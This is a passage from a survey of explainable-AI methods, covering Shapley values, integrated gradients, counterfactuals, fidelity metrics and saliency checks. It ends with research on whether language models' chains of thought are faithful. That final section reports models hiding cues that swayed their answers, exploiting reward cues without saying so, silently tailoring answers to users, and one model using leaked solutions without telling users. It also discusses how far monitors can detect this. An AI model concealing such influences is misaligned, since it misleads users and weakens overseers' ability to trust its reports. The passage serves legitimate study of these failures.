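Most models can't make a prediction with a feature missing, so a substitute value is needed. The simplest option is to take it from a baseline, which is a fixed input. The fraud calculation used an ordinary domestic payment as its baseline. If the bank uses a domestic casino payment instead, the score rises from 20 to 80, and the foreign location gets all 60 points. The casino gets none because the baseline already has that feature.

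An arbitrary baseline can produce arbitrary results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that includes gender and uses zero as the baseline for every feature. Being male contributes nothing to a man's score if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model makes the same predictions either way. Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that has the applicant's own age, so that the explanation covers only things she can change.

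We can average over many past cases to avoid relying on one baseline, commonly in one of two ways. *Marginal* Shapley values fill in absent features from randomly chosen cases. *Conditional* Shapley values use only cases that match the features already present. The two agree when features are independent, but not when they are correlated.

Take a cardholder who gambles only when she is abroad and spends money on nothing else there. Half of her past payments were at foreign casinos and half were ordinary domestic ones, so her average score is (10 + 80)/2 = 45. The Shapley values now have to explain a difference of 35. When only the foreign location is present, the marginal method fills in "casino" half the time and gets (30 + 80)/2 = 55. The conditional method gets 80, because all her foreign payments were at casinos. The full results are:

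| Replacement for absent features | Foreign | Casino | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domestic payment | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Domestic casino payment | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Random past payments (marginal) | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Matching past payments (conditional) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

Suppose a second model ignores casinos and scores domestic payments at 10 and foreign ones at 80. It gives the same score as the first model to every payment she has made, so the conditional values are still 17.5 each, even though the second model doesn't use the casino feature. The marginal values change to 35 and 0, which correctly shows that only location matters. But the marginal method distinguishes the two models by their scores for payments she never makes, such as a foreign restaurant bill, and nobody has checked those scores against real outcomes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature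 importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two methods a catch-22.

Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which gives marginal values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal values are correct because dropping a feature from a model means intervening on its input. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the opposite argument, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability.

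Chen and colleagues think marginal and conditional values suit different purposes. A programmer who wants to know which inputs the code uses needs marginal values. An auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a substitute for race may prefer conditional values, because race receives a nonzero value if it is correlated with the features the model uses. That value does not show that race is an input. In a diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi tested, seven of the ten features had no effect on any prediction, but all of them received nonzero conditional values.

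Conditional values are also harder to estimate. A patient may be the only one in the data whose height is exactly 5.879 feet. When this happens for every feature, whichever one we add first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Analysts can accept approximate matches or train another model to fill in the missing values, but with another model, the explanation depends on the quality of a second black box. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes the second approach, using networks of the kind that now lead TabArena.

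### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a prediction measures how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes slightly. Software for training neural networks already calculates gradients, so using them to make a heat map of an image takes little extra computation. But gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so they can be zero for a feature that had a large effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its one input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if the input were 0.

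Their solution, integrated gradients, measures how the prediction builds up between a baseline and the actual input. The user chooses a baseline, such as a black image, and generates a series of images that change gradually from the baseline to the photograph. The program calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount that the pixel changed:

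IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the input's contribution is 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1, the full change in the output. The contributions always sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction, as Shapley values do. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of this difference. On a network that graded eye disease, the highlighted pixels fell mainly on lesions in the retina, with positive values around the edges and negative ones inside.

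Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes agree. If we write the fraud score as 10 + 20a + 10b + 40ab and let a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the average gradients are 40 and 30, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods disagree about a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it stays smaller as both inputs rise proportionally from zero. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output while the other is zero.

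The result depends on the baseline here too. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero, even if the pixel is part of a black beak that identifies the bird. The method also needs a model with useful gradients. A decision tree's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Other methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the prediction score backwards through the network, each using its own rules. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that either method can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and propose that researchers report choices such as the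 baseline with every heat map or ranking.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In its most common form, the method searches for the nearest input x′ with a different outcome:

minimise distance(x, x′) such that decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 23%, and an applicant's risk is 25%. For applications close to hers, borrowing $1,000 less lowers the risk by 0.5 points, and earning $1,000 more lowers it by 0.2 points. She could get the loan by borrowing $4,000 less or by earning $10,000 more. The first change is smaller in dollars. But if loan requests typically vary by $5,000 and incomes by $40,000, the first change is 0.8 of a typical variation and the second is 0.25. The user has to decide how to measure the distance between applications,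 and that determines which change the explanation ranks as smallest.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses a version that replaces features with preset values, such as the average. An explanation is a set of replacements that changes the decision only if all of them are made. The program first makes the replacement that lowers the score most, then adds others until the decision changes. It then removes any unnecessary ones and looks for further explanations. Users can set a penalty for changing each feature, so that the program favours changes that are useful to know about. For a patient with a high risk of heart attack, an infinite penalty on changing his sex would lead the program to return changes in his daily habits instead.

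### One loan refusal, explained in two ways

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared this method with SHAP on 71,938 three-year loans, all at 13% interest, from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression with 12 features and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimated risk was above 23%. One refused applicant had asked for $12,372 more than the average loan and earned $15,065 less than the average borrower.

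They applied SHAP to the decision (1 for refusal and 0 for approval), not to the estimated risk. This can change the result considerably. In the fraud example, if the bank blocks every payment with a score of 25 or more, it blocks all foreign payments and no domestic ones. The casino therefore has a Shapley value of zero for the decision, although its value for the score is 30.

For the refused applicant, loan amount had the largest SHAP value, but there were 15 counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then considered only the loan amount and income, which an applicant might be able to change. SHAP gave each a value of 0.5. The counterfactual method showed that either an average loan amount or an average income would have been enough for approval. When the researchers made the lender stricter by lowering the limit to 20.5%, the applicant needed both changes. SHAP still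 gave each feature 0.5, because the two features had equal roles in both cases and their values had to add up to 1.

SHAP divides responsibility for the refusal among the applicant's features, while the counterfactual shows what would have reversed it. An applicant deciding what to do next needs the counterfactual, because SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.5 don't show whether one change would be enough. A lender studying what drives its refusals in general may find SHAP more convenient, because one set of numbers per applicant is easier to compare than 15 alternatives.

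Counterfactuals also depend on the values used to replace features. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the values they would expect for similar approved applicants instead of averages, the loan amount was only $1 higher than expected and income was $32,926 lower. Income became the only explanation. They took the $1 difference to mean that similar people ask for similar amounts. But they predicted each feature from all the others, including the monthly instalment, which almost completely determines the loan amount when the interest rate and length are fixed. The predicted loan amount would therefore have been nearly perfect whatever similar people had asked for.

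The instalment also affects the original explanation. The method replaced the loan amount with the average but left the instalment more than $400 a month too high, so it tested the model on a loan that could not exist. If the applicant asked for less, both features would change, and the model's output could differ.

### The model and the world

All of these methods describe how a model's predictions depend on its inputs, which can differ from cause and effect in the world. SHAP applied to the pneumonia model could correctly show that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects patients. Molnar and colleagues note that analysts often want to learn about the process that produced the data, and that an explanation can help only if the model represents that process well.

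Counterfactual explanations are easy to misread in this way because they are phrased as causal claims. "You would have got the loan if your income had been higher" is a causal claim about the lender's program, and anyone with access can test it by changing the income and running the program again. It does not mean that a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay. It also does not guarantee approval if she finds a better-paid job, since a new job could also change her debts or credit history.

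Some methods are designed to account for these indirect effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. To use it, an analyst must already know something about which features cause which, and in most applications this is unknown. Even with that knowledge, the result only explains why the model predicted default and doesn't establish what would cause a borrower to default.

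## When do post-hoc explanations misdescribe a model?

If an explanation describes a model well, someone who has only the explanation should be able to predict much of what the model will do. Selbæk and Hammer therefore test an explanation by rebuilding the model's predictions from it and measuring how closely they match the real ones.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

The test needs one curve for each feature, which partial dependence and ALE plots already provide. The program shifts every curve so that its average height is zero, reads off the height at a person's value of each feature, and adds the heights together:

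rebuilt prediction = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_k(x_k)

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20% risk of default on average. For one applicant, the curves add 5 percentage points for her debts and subtract 2 for her income, which gives a rebuilt prediction of 23%. If the model itself predicts 27%, the curves leave 4 points of its prediction unexplained.

SHAP and LIME explain one person at a time, so the program first turns their numbers into curves. For each feature, it sorts training cases into 20 groups by value, averages the contributions in each group, and joins the averages with straight lines. For LIME, it converts the slopes into contributions before this. The program fits only the overall level to the model's predictions, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

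The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictions reproduce. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than giving the average prediction every time, and a negative score is worse than that. Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of black-box model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on each of 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets. The table gives averages over the real datasets.

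| Explanation | Curves as drawn | Curves shuffled | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling assigns each curve's heights to the wrong feature values. The scores then fall below zero, which shows that the test responds to what the explanation contains. Rescaling multiplies each curve by the factor that best fits the model's predictions. It helps LIME most because LIME's default settings shrink its slopes, which makes its curves too flat even where their shape is right.

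As a further check, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for people with roughly the same value of a feature, for each value of that feature, without using an explanation method. After rescaling, these curves scored 0.781, slightly lower than SHAP, ALE or partial dependence. Most of what the three methods convey about a model as a whole is therefore available from a much cruder summary.

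### How correlated features change the ranking

SHAP leads in the table, but it is not the best method for every dataset. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary of a model among those that use one curve per feature. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP never beat partial dependence, though it trailed by only 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP won on 12 out of 13.

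Partial dependence does badly when features are correlated because it averages in predictions for people with improbable combinations of features. How much this matters depends on the model. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of features, partial dependence curves scored 0.905 for random forests and 0.885 for boosted trees, but only 0.623 for support vector machines and 0.541 for neural networks. The likely reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a tree can only output values learned from its training data, whereas a neural network may give extreme predictions for combinations absent from that data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoids improbable combinations, but its lead of 0.011 over partial dependence on the real data could easily be chance. Interactions between features may have cancelled its advantage.

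The paper estimates that using the curves without rescaling them lowers R² by only 1 to 2% at the correlations typical of real data. This seems too optimistic, because the estimate comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. On the real datasets, rescaling raised partial dependence's score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. The researchers also left out another real dataset because partial dependence described one support vector machine so badly that the result dominated every average. An analyst who reads effects straight off a partial dependence plot may therefore get their sizes badly wrong and be unable to tell from the plot.

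### A black box with explanations, or a GAM?

On the eight real datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM trained directly on the outcomes and 0.895 for predictions rebuilt from the SHAP curves. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations "performs well", since it keeps its accuracy and its explanations convey nearly as much about the task as the GAM does. They present this as some evidence against Rudin's position but don't think it settles the debate.

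The accuracy gap exists for a GAM without two-feature terms. An EBM, which includes such terms, came within 0.01 of the best model on most of TabArena's binary classification tasks. On the other hand, 0.917 is an average over four types of black-box model, so a team that picked the best type for each dataset would have done at least as well.

Rudin's objection is that explanations do not match the black box. The comparison between 0.895 and 0.900 is less relevant to this objection, because it measures how well the explanation predicts real outcomes. Across all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves failed to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. Much of the missing variation comes from interactions between features, which also give the black box its advantage over the GAM. The curves therefore describe roughly what a GAM could have done and leave out the reason for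 choosing the black box. They would be least useful to an applicant whom the lender refused because of an unusual combination of features. A GAM's own curves account for every one of its predictions exactly.

The test somewhat understates what SHAP can show, because averaging contributions into curves discards information about individuals. An applicant's own SHAP values include the effects of interactions in her case, but they don't show how much of each value comes from an interaction, as with the payment at a foreign casino.

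The study gives some evidence against Rudin's expectation that interpretable models will be equally accurate, but also some evidence for her claim that explanations are incomplete. It is consistent with her proposed rule, which would forbid a black box only if an interpretable model performs as well.

### Metrics that prefer a damaged explanation

Selbæk and Hammer tested their own metric and five of the many others that researchers have proposed for scoring explanations. They deliberately damaged explanations by adding random noise to the curves or shuffling them, then counted how often each metric rated the intact version higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

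| Metric | Noise half the curve's size | Noise twice the curve's size | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

The sparseness and complexity metrics usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Both score an explanation better when it gives most of the credit to a few features, and noise tends to concentrate credit this way by inflating some features at random. Neither metric was designed to measure faithfulness, but readers may assume they do when a benchmark reports them alongside faithfulness scores.

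Infidelity is supposed to measure faithfulness. It is computed by making small random changes to the input and comparing the change in the prediction with the change the explanation implies. It handled heavy noise but gave the shuffled explanation a better score about two times out of three. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values, and infidelity depends largely on size.

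Faithfulness correlation did best, although its lead over the rebuilt predictions is small enough to be due to chance. It replaces groups of features with their averages and checks whether the prediction changes most when the explanation implies it should. Max-sensitivity also did well, but it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that was the same for everybody would get a perfect score.

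The experiment damaged curves, which the rebuilding test relies on, so other kinds of damage might produce a different order. Still, a metric that scores a shuffled explanation above the original is not a reliable way to detect a false one. SHAP values always sum to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but this does not show that the individual values are correct. In the fraud example, values of 40 and 30 sum to 70, but so would made-up values of 5 and 65.

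### What SHAP values cannot guarantee

If a SHAP explanation attributes +10 points of an applicant's risk to her debts, she may conclude that paying off some debt would lower her risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conclusion may be no more reliable than a guess unless she knows more about the model.

Two models can give the same SHAP explanation for a prediction even when changing a feature would move their predictions in opposite directions. In a model with only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models use only an applicant's debt, both give her a risk of 25%, and both average 15% over past applicants. Her debt then has a SHAP value of +10 percentage points in each. In the first model, risk rises with debt around her current level. In the second it falls, and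 different predictions for people with much larger or smaller debts keep the average at 15%. Paying off a little debt would therefore lower her predicted risk under the first model and raise it under the second.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, under three conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that its values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that if a model just adds up separate curves, each feature's value depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients are both.
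- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the baseline cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Now take any rule for deciding from the explanation whether risk rises or falls with debt. Let its sensitivity be the chance that it recognises a falling model, and its specificity the chance that it recognises a rising one, each for the worst model of that kind. Then

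sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all near the person's value, so a SHAP value of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores small changes in the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, a conclusion that would need separate evidence.

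The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, and ordinary training might rarely produce the models for which explanations fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanations had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

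SHAP values were never meant to show how a model's output would change if a feature changed, so the applicant is mistaken to read them as advice. The result still matters because people do use them this way.

All the methods tested describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly gives the effect of a small enough change. Anyone who can run the model can change the debt figure and see whether the prediction changes. This can take many runs if several features might matter together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test of whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a prediction. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

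The theorem does not cover decision trees, because their output changes in jumps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, where an explanation is informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other cases, given what the user already knows. SHAP is uninformative about a tree that may be arbitrarily deep, but informative about one whose depth has a known limit. Collecting explanations for many people does not make them informative about a tree of unlimited depth, since a deep enough tree can match any finite number of explanations and still give any output on other cases.

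How much a user learns from a counterfactual depends on how the program finds it. If the program guarantees that the counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, the user learns that every closer input gets the original decision, which is informative for any model. Most programs use a faster search without that guarantee, so the user learns the decision for only one other input.

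This definition of "informative" is demanding. SHAP values for a GAM give the exact height of each curve at the person's values, relative to the curve's average. Yet they count as uninformative if the curves could be arbitrarily jagged, because a curve's height at one point then can't be used to infer its height nearby. Few real models are that erratic, but the person who receives an explanation usually has no assurance of this. Günther and colleagues suggest including such an assurance in the explanation, for example a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

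### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the model

Several years earlier, researchers had found a cruder failure in saliency maps, the heat maps used to explain image classifiers' predictions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

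Maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last image-like layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values were soon scrambled, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

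A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorising. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the resulting map for a sensible explanation.

Later work showed that the test has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because its maps picked out the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. When a photograph contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high, because some of the image's structure survives when the weights are randomised from the output backwards.

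The problem persists in newer networks. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a model that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures from its apple classes. It compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Randomising the final layer reduced the correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When the last feature block was randomised as well, the correlation for SmoothGrad was 0.81. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially only when the randomisation reached earlier layers.

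*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that the explanation maps from most methods depended on the learned weights. But most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the researchers shuffled a photograph's pixels, which removes the shapes in it. Dependence on the weights is therefore not enough to show that a map describes the model accurately, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also depend on them.

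### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often give different answers about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement doesn't show that any method is wrong if the methods compute different quantities, as they usually do.

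They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and then measuring the error from using too few samples. The disagreement counts against a method only if all of these match. However, a method that gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings is unstable.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to how they fill in absent features and how they treat interactions. It looks for regions of the data where these choices make no difference. For casino payments in the fraud model, for example, a foreign location always adds 60 points, so the methods agree. Reporting casino payments and other payments separately also shows the interaction, which a single SHAP value of 40 hides.

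### Equally good models that rely on different features

Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. Logistic regression and the two-layer additive model differed on credit use in the FICO data, and Rudin and colleagues found similar conflicts among other models that predict about equally well. The table shows how much each model's loss rose when they scrambled a feature's values.

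| Model | Existing risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

An analyst who had trained only the boosted trees would report that the existing risk score matters most, although the additive model barely uses it. That would be correct about the trees, but it would not show what predicts default. To learn about the data, the analyst would have to compare many good models and report the range of importance for each feature. For the existing risk score, that range is 1% to 18% across these four models alone.

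*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found the same pattern on 24 datasets. It compared the SHAP values of pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no prediction, and in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons the rank correlation was below 0.5. The SHAP values mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between trees and linear models. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the underlying scores, since the models had to match only in their yes-or-no answers.

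Even retraining the same type of model can change how features are ranked by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose that income and the debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the ratio. Faithful rankings for the two models must put these features in opposite orders, so a single ranking used for both must either be wrong about one model or treat the features as tied. Rankings were unstable in this way on 68% of 77 public datasets.

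Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied where their order is unclear. This gives a more stable estimate of which features such models tend to use. But a lender that deploys one of these models has to explain that model, and the average may not describe it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for correlated features and shows that attributing predictions to groups of features can avoid it. The lender could then report a single value for income and debt together, which is more reliable but gives an applicant less information.

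A model's owner can also exploit the freedom to choose among models and methods to make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Tasks where the methods work

Post-hoc explanations are most useful when someone can check them. Researchers used LIME to find that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", and they could confirm the word's coincidental correlation with a label by counting words in the training data. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a rough guide for debugging a model or exploring data, where an occasional wrong lead may do little harm. For example, a developer who suspects that a model uses a watermark can remove the watermark and run the model again.

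Direct evidence also comes from tasks designed so that researchers knew which part of the input determined the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures with two objects, one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object. The pictures were much simpler than most photographs, so the result shows that these methods can find the right object, but not that they usually will.

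*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a version of integrated gradients that accounts for which features are known to influence which others. On simulated and real single-cell data, it identified the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) behind a cell's response better than the methods it was compared with, and it could handle thousands of genes. Like causal Shapley values, it needs a map of causes and effects in advance.

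## What can a language model's stated reasoning and its internals reveal?

Feature attribution can score the words in a language model's prompt much as it scores the features of a loan application. Language models also provide two kinds of evidence that a credit model does not. They can write out reasoning in ordinary sentences, and researchers with access to the network can study its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text.

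### Reasoning before and after the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces each token based on the text before it, so the working can affect the answer. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards cannot have affected the answer, and is post-hoc in the same sense as a SHAP value.

Neither kind of text has to be faithful. The way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that its reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer, or that the answer depends on every step. To test the second point, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

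To look for omissions, researchers plant a cue:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes to D, count the cue as having influenced the model.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in the second run acknowledges the cue.

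The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. If a cue changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of cue to test how often models' reasoning mentions a cue that influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young recounts that the unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the cue for lack of space. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit cues for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

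### How the result depends on the cue and the judge

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. In about a third of the runs with a written cue, the model switched to the cued answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the model acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

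DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice its earlier rate. This increase doesn't establish that models have become much more faithful since 2025, because the studies differed. Young's cues were more explicit, and one included an instruction to use the leaked answer. Young also suggests that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the developer may have updated the model.

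Young also scored every case with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two methods' estimates of how often the reasoning acknowledged each cue.

| Cue | Switched answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
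| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results differ most when the cue is a professor's opinion. A chain of thought might mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on scientific grounds. The phrase search counted any mention as faithful, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach its answer. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

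Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select an answer and didn't ask what had influenced it.

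Such omissions also occur in practical work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. The sample was small, but someone who read only the final message would often have thought the model had solved the problem itself.

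### Cues in emails, files and search results

Models that work as agents get much of their information through tools, for example by opening a user's email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether getting information this way affects what a model discloses in its reasoning. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence arrives either in the user's message or through a tool. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

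Gema and colleagues looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference. All 15 open-weight models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The researchers also calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating a decision to do so:

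silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a stated decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those come with a stated decision, the rate of silent following is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In every model, the rate of silent following was higher for tool results than for user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Some of this may be coincidence. Each preference has only two sides, so an answer can match the user's side even if the evidence had no effect, in which case there is no decision for the reasoning to report. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only scenarios where the model took no firm position without the evidence. But if tool results influence models less, coincidental matches could still account for part of the difference.

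In this study, GPT-OSS-120B often followed the user's preference, but its reasoning seldom included a decision to do so. In Young's study, it had the second-highest faithfulness rate, at 84.9%. A model's score on one kind of cue is therefore a poor guide to whether its reasoning will mention another.

Instructing models to name the source of each piece of information and state how it shaped the answer helped only some of them. The gap in disclosure between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because they more often followed user messages without saying so.

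Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. If a model states that it used a leaked answer key, an auditor has something to investigate, although a model that doesn't mention a key may still have used one. Gema and colleagues tested this usefulness by asking another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge whether answers had been tailored to a preference. Given the context, the reasoning and the answer, the judge had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning contributed 0.01 to 0.02 of this when the evidence was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the evidence came through a tool. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the reasoning in every condition.

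### Probes, feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

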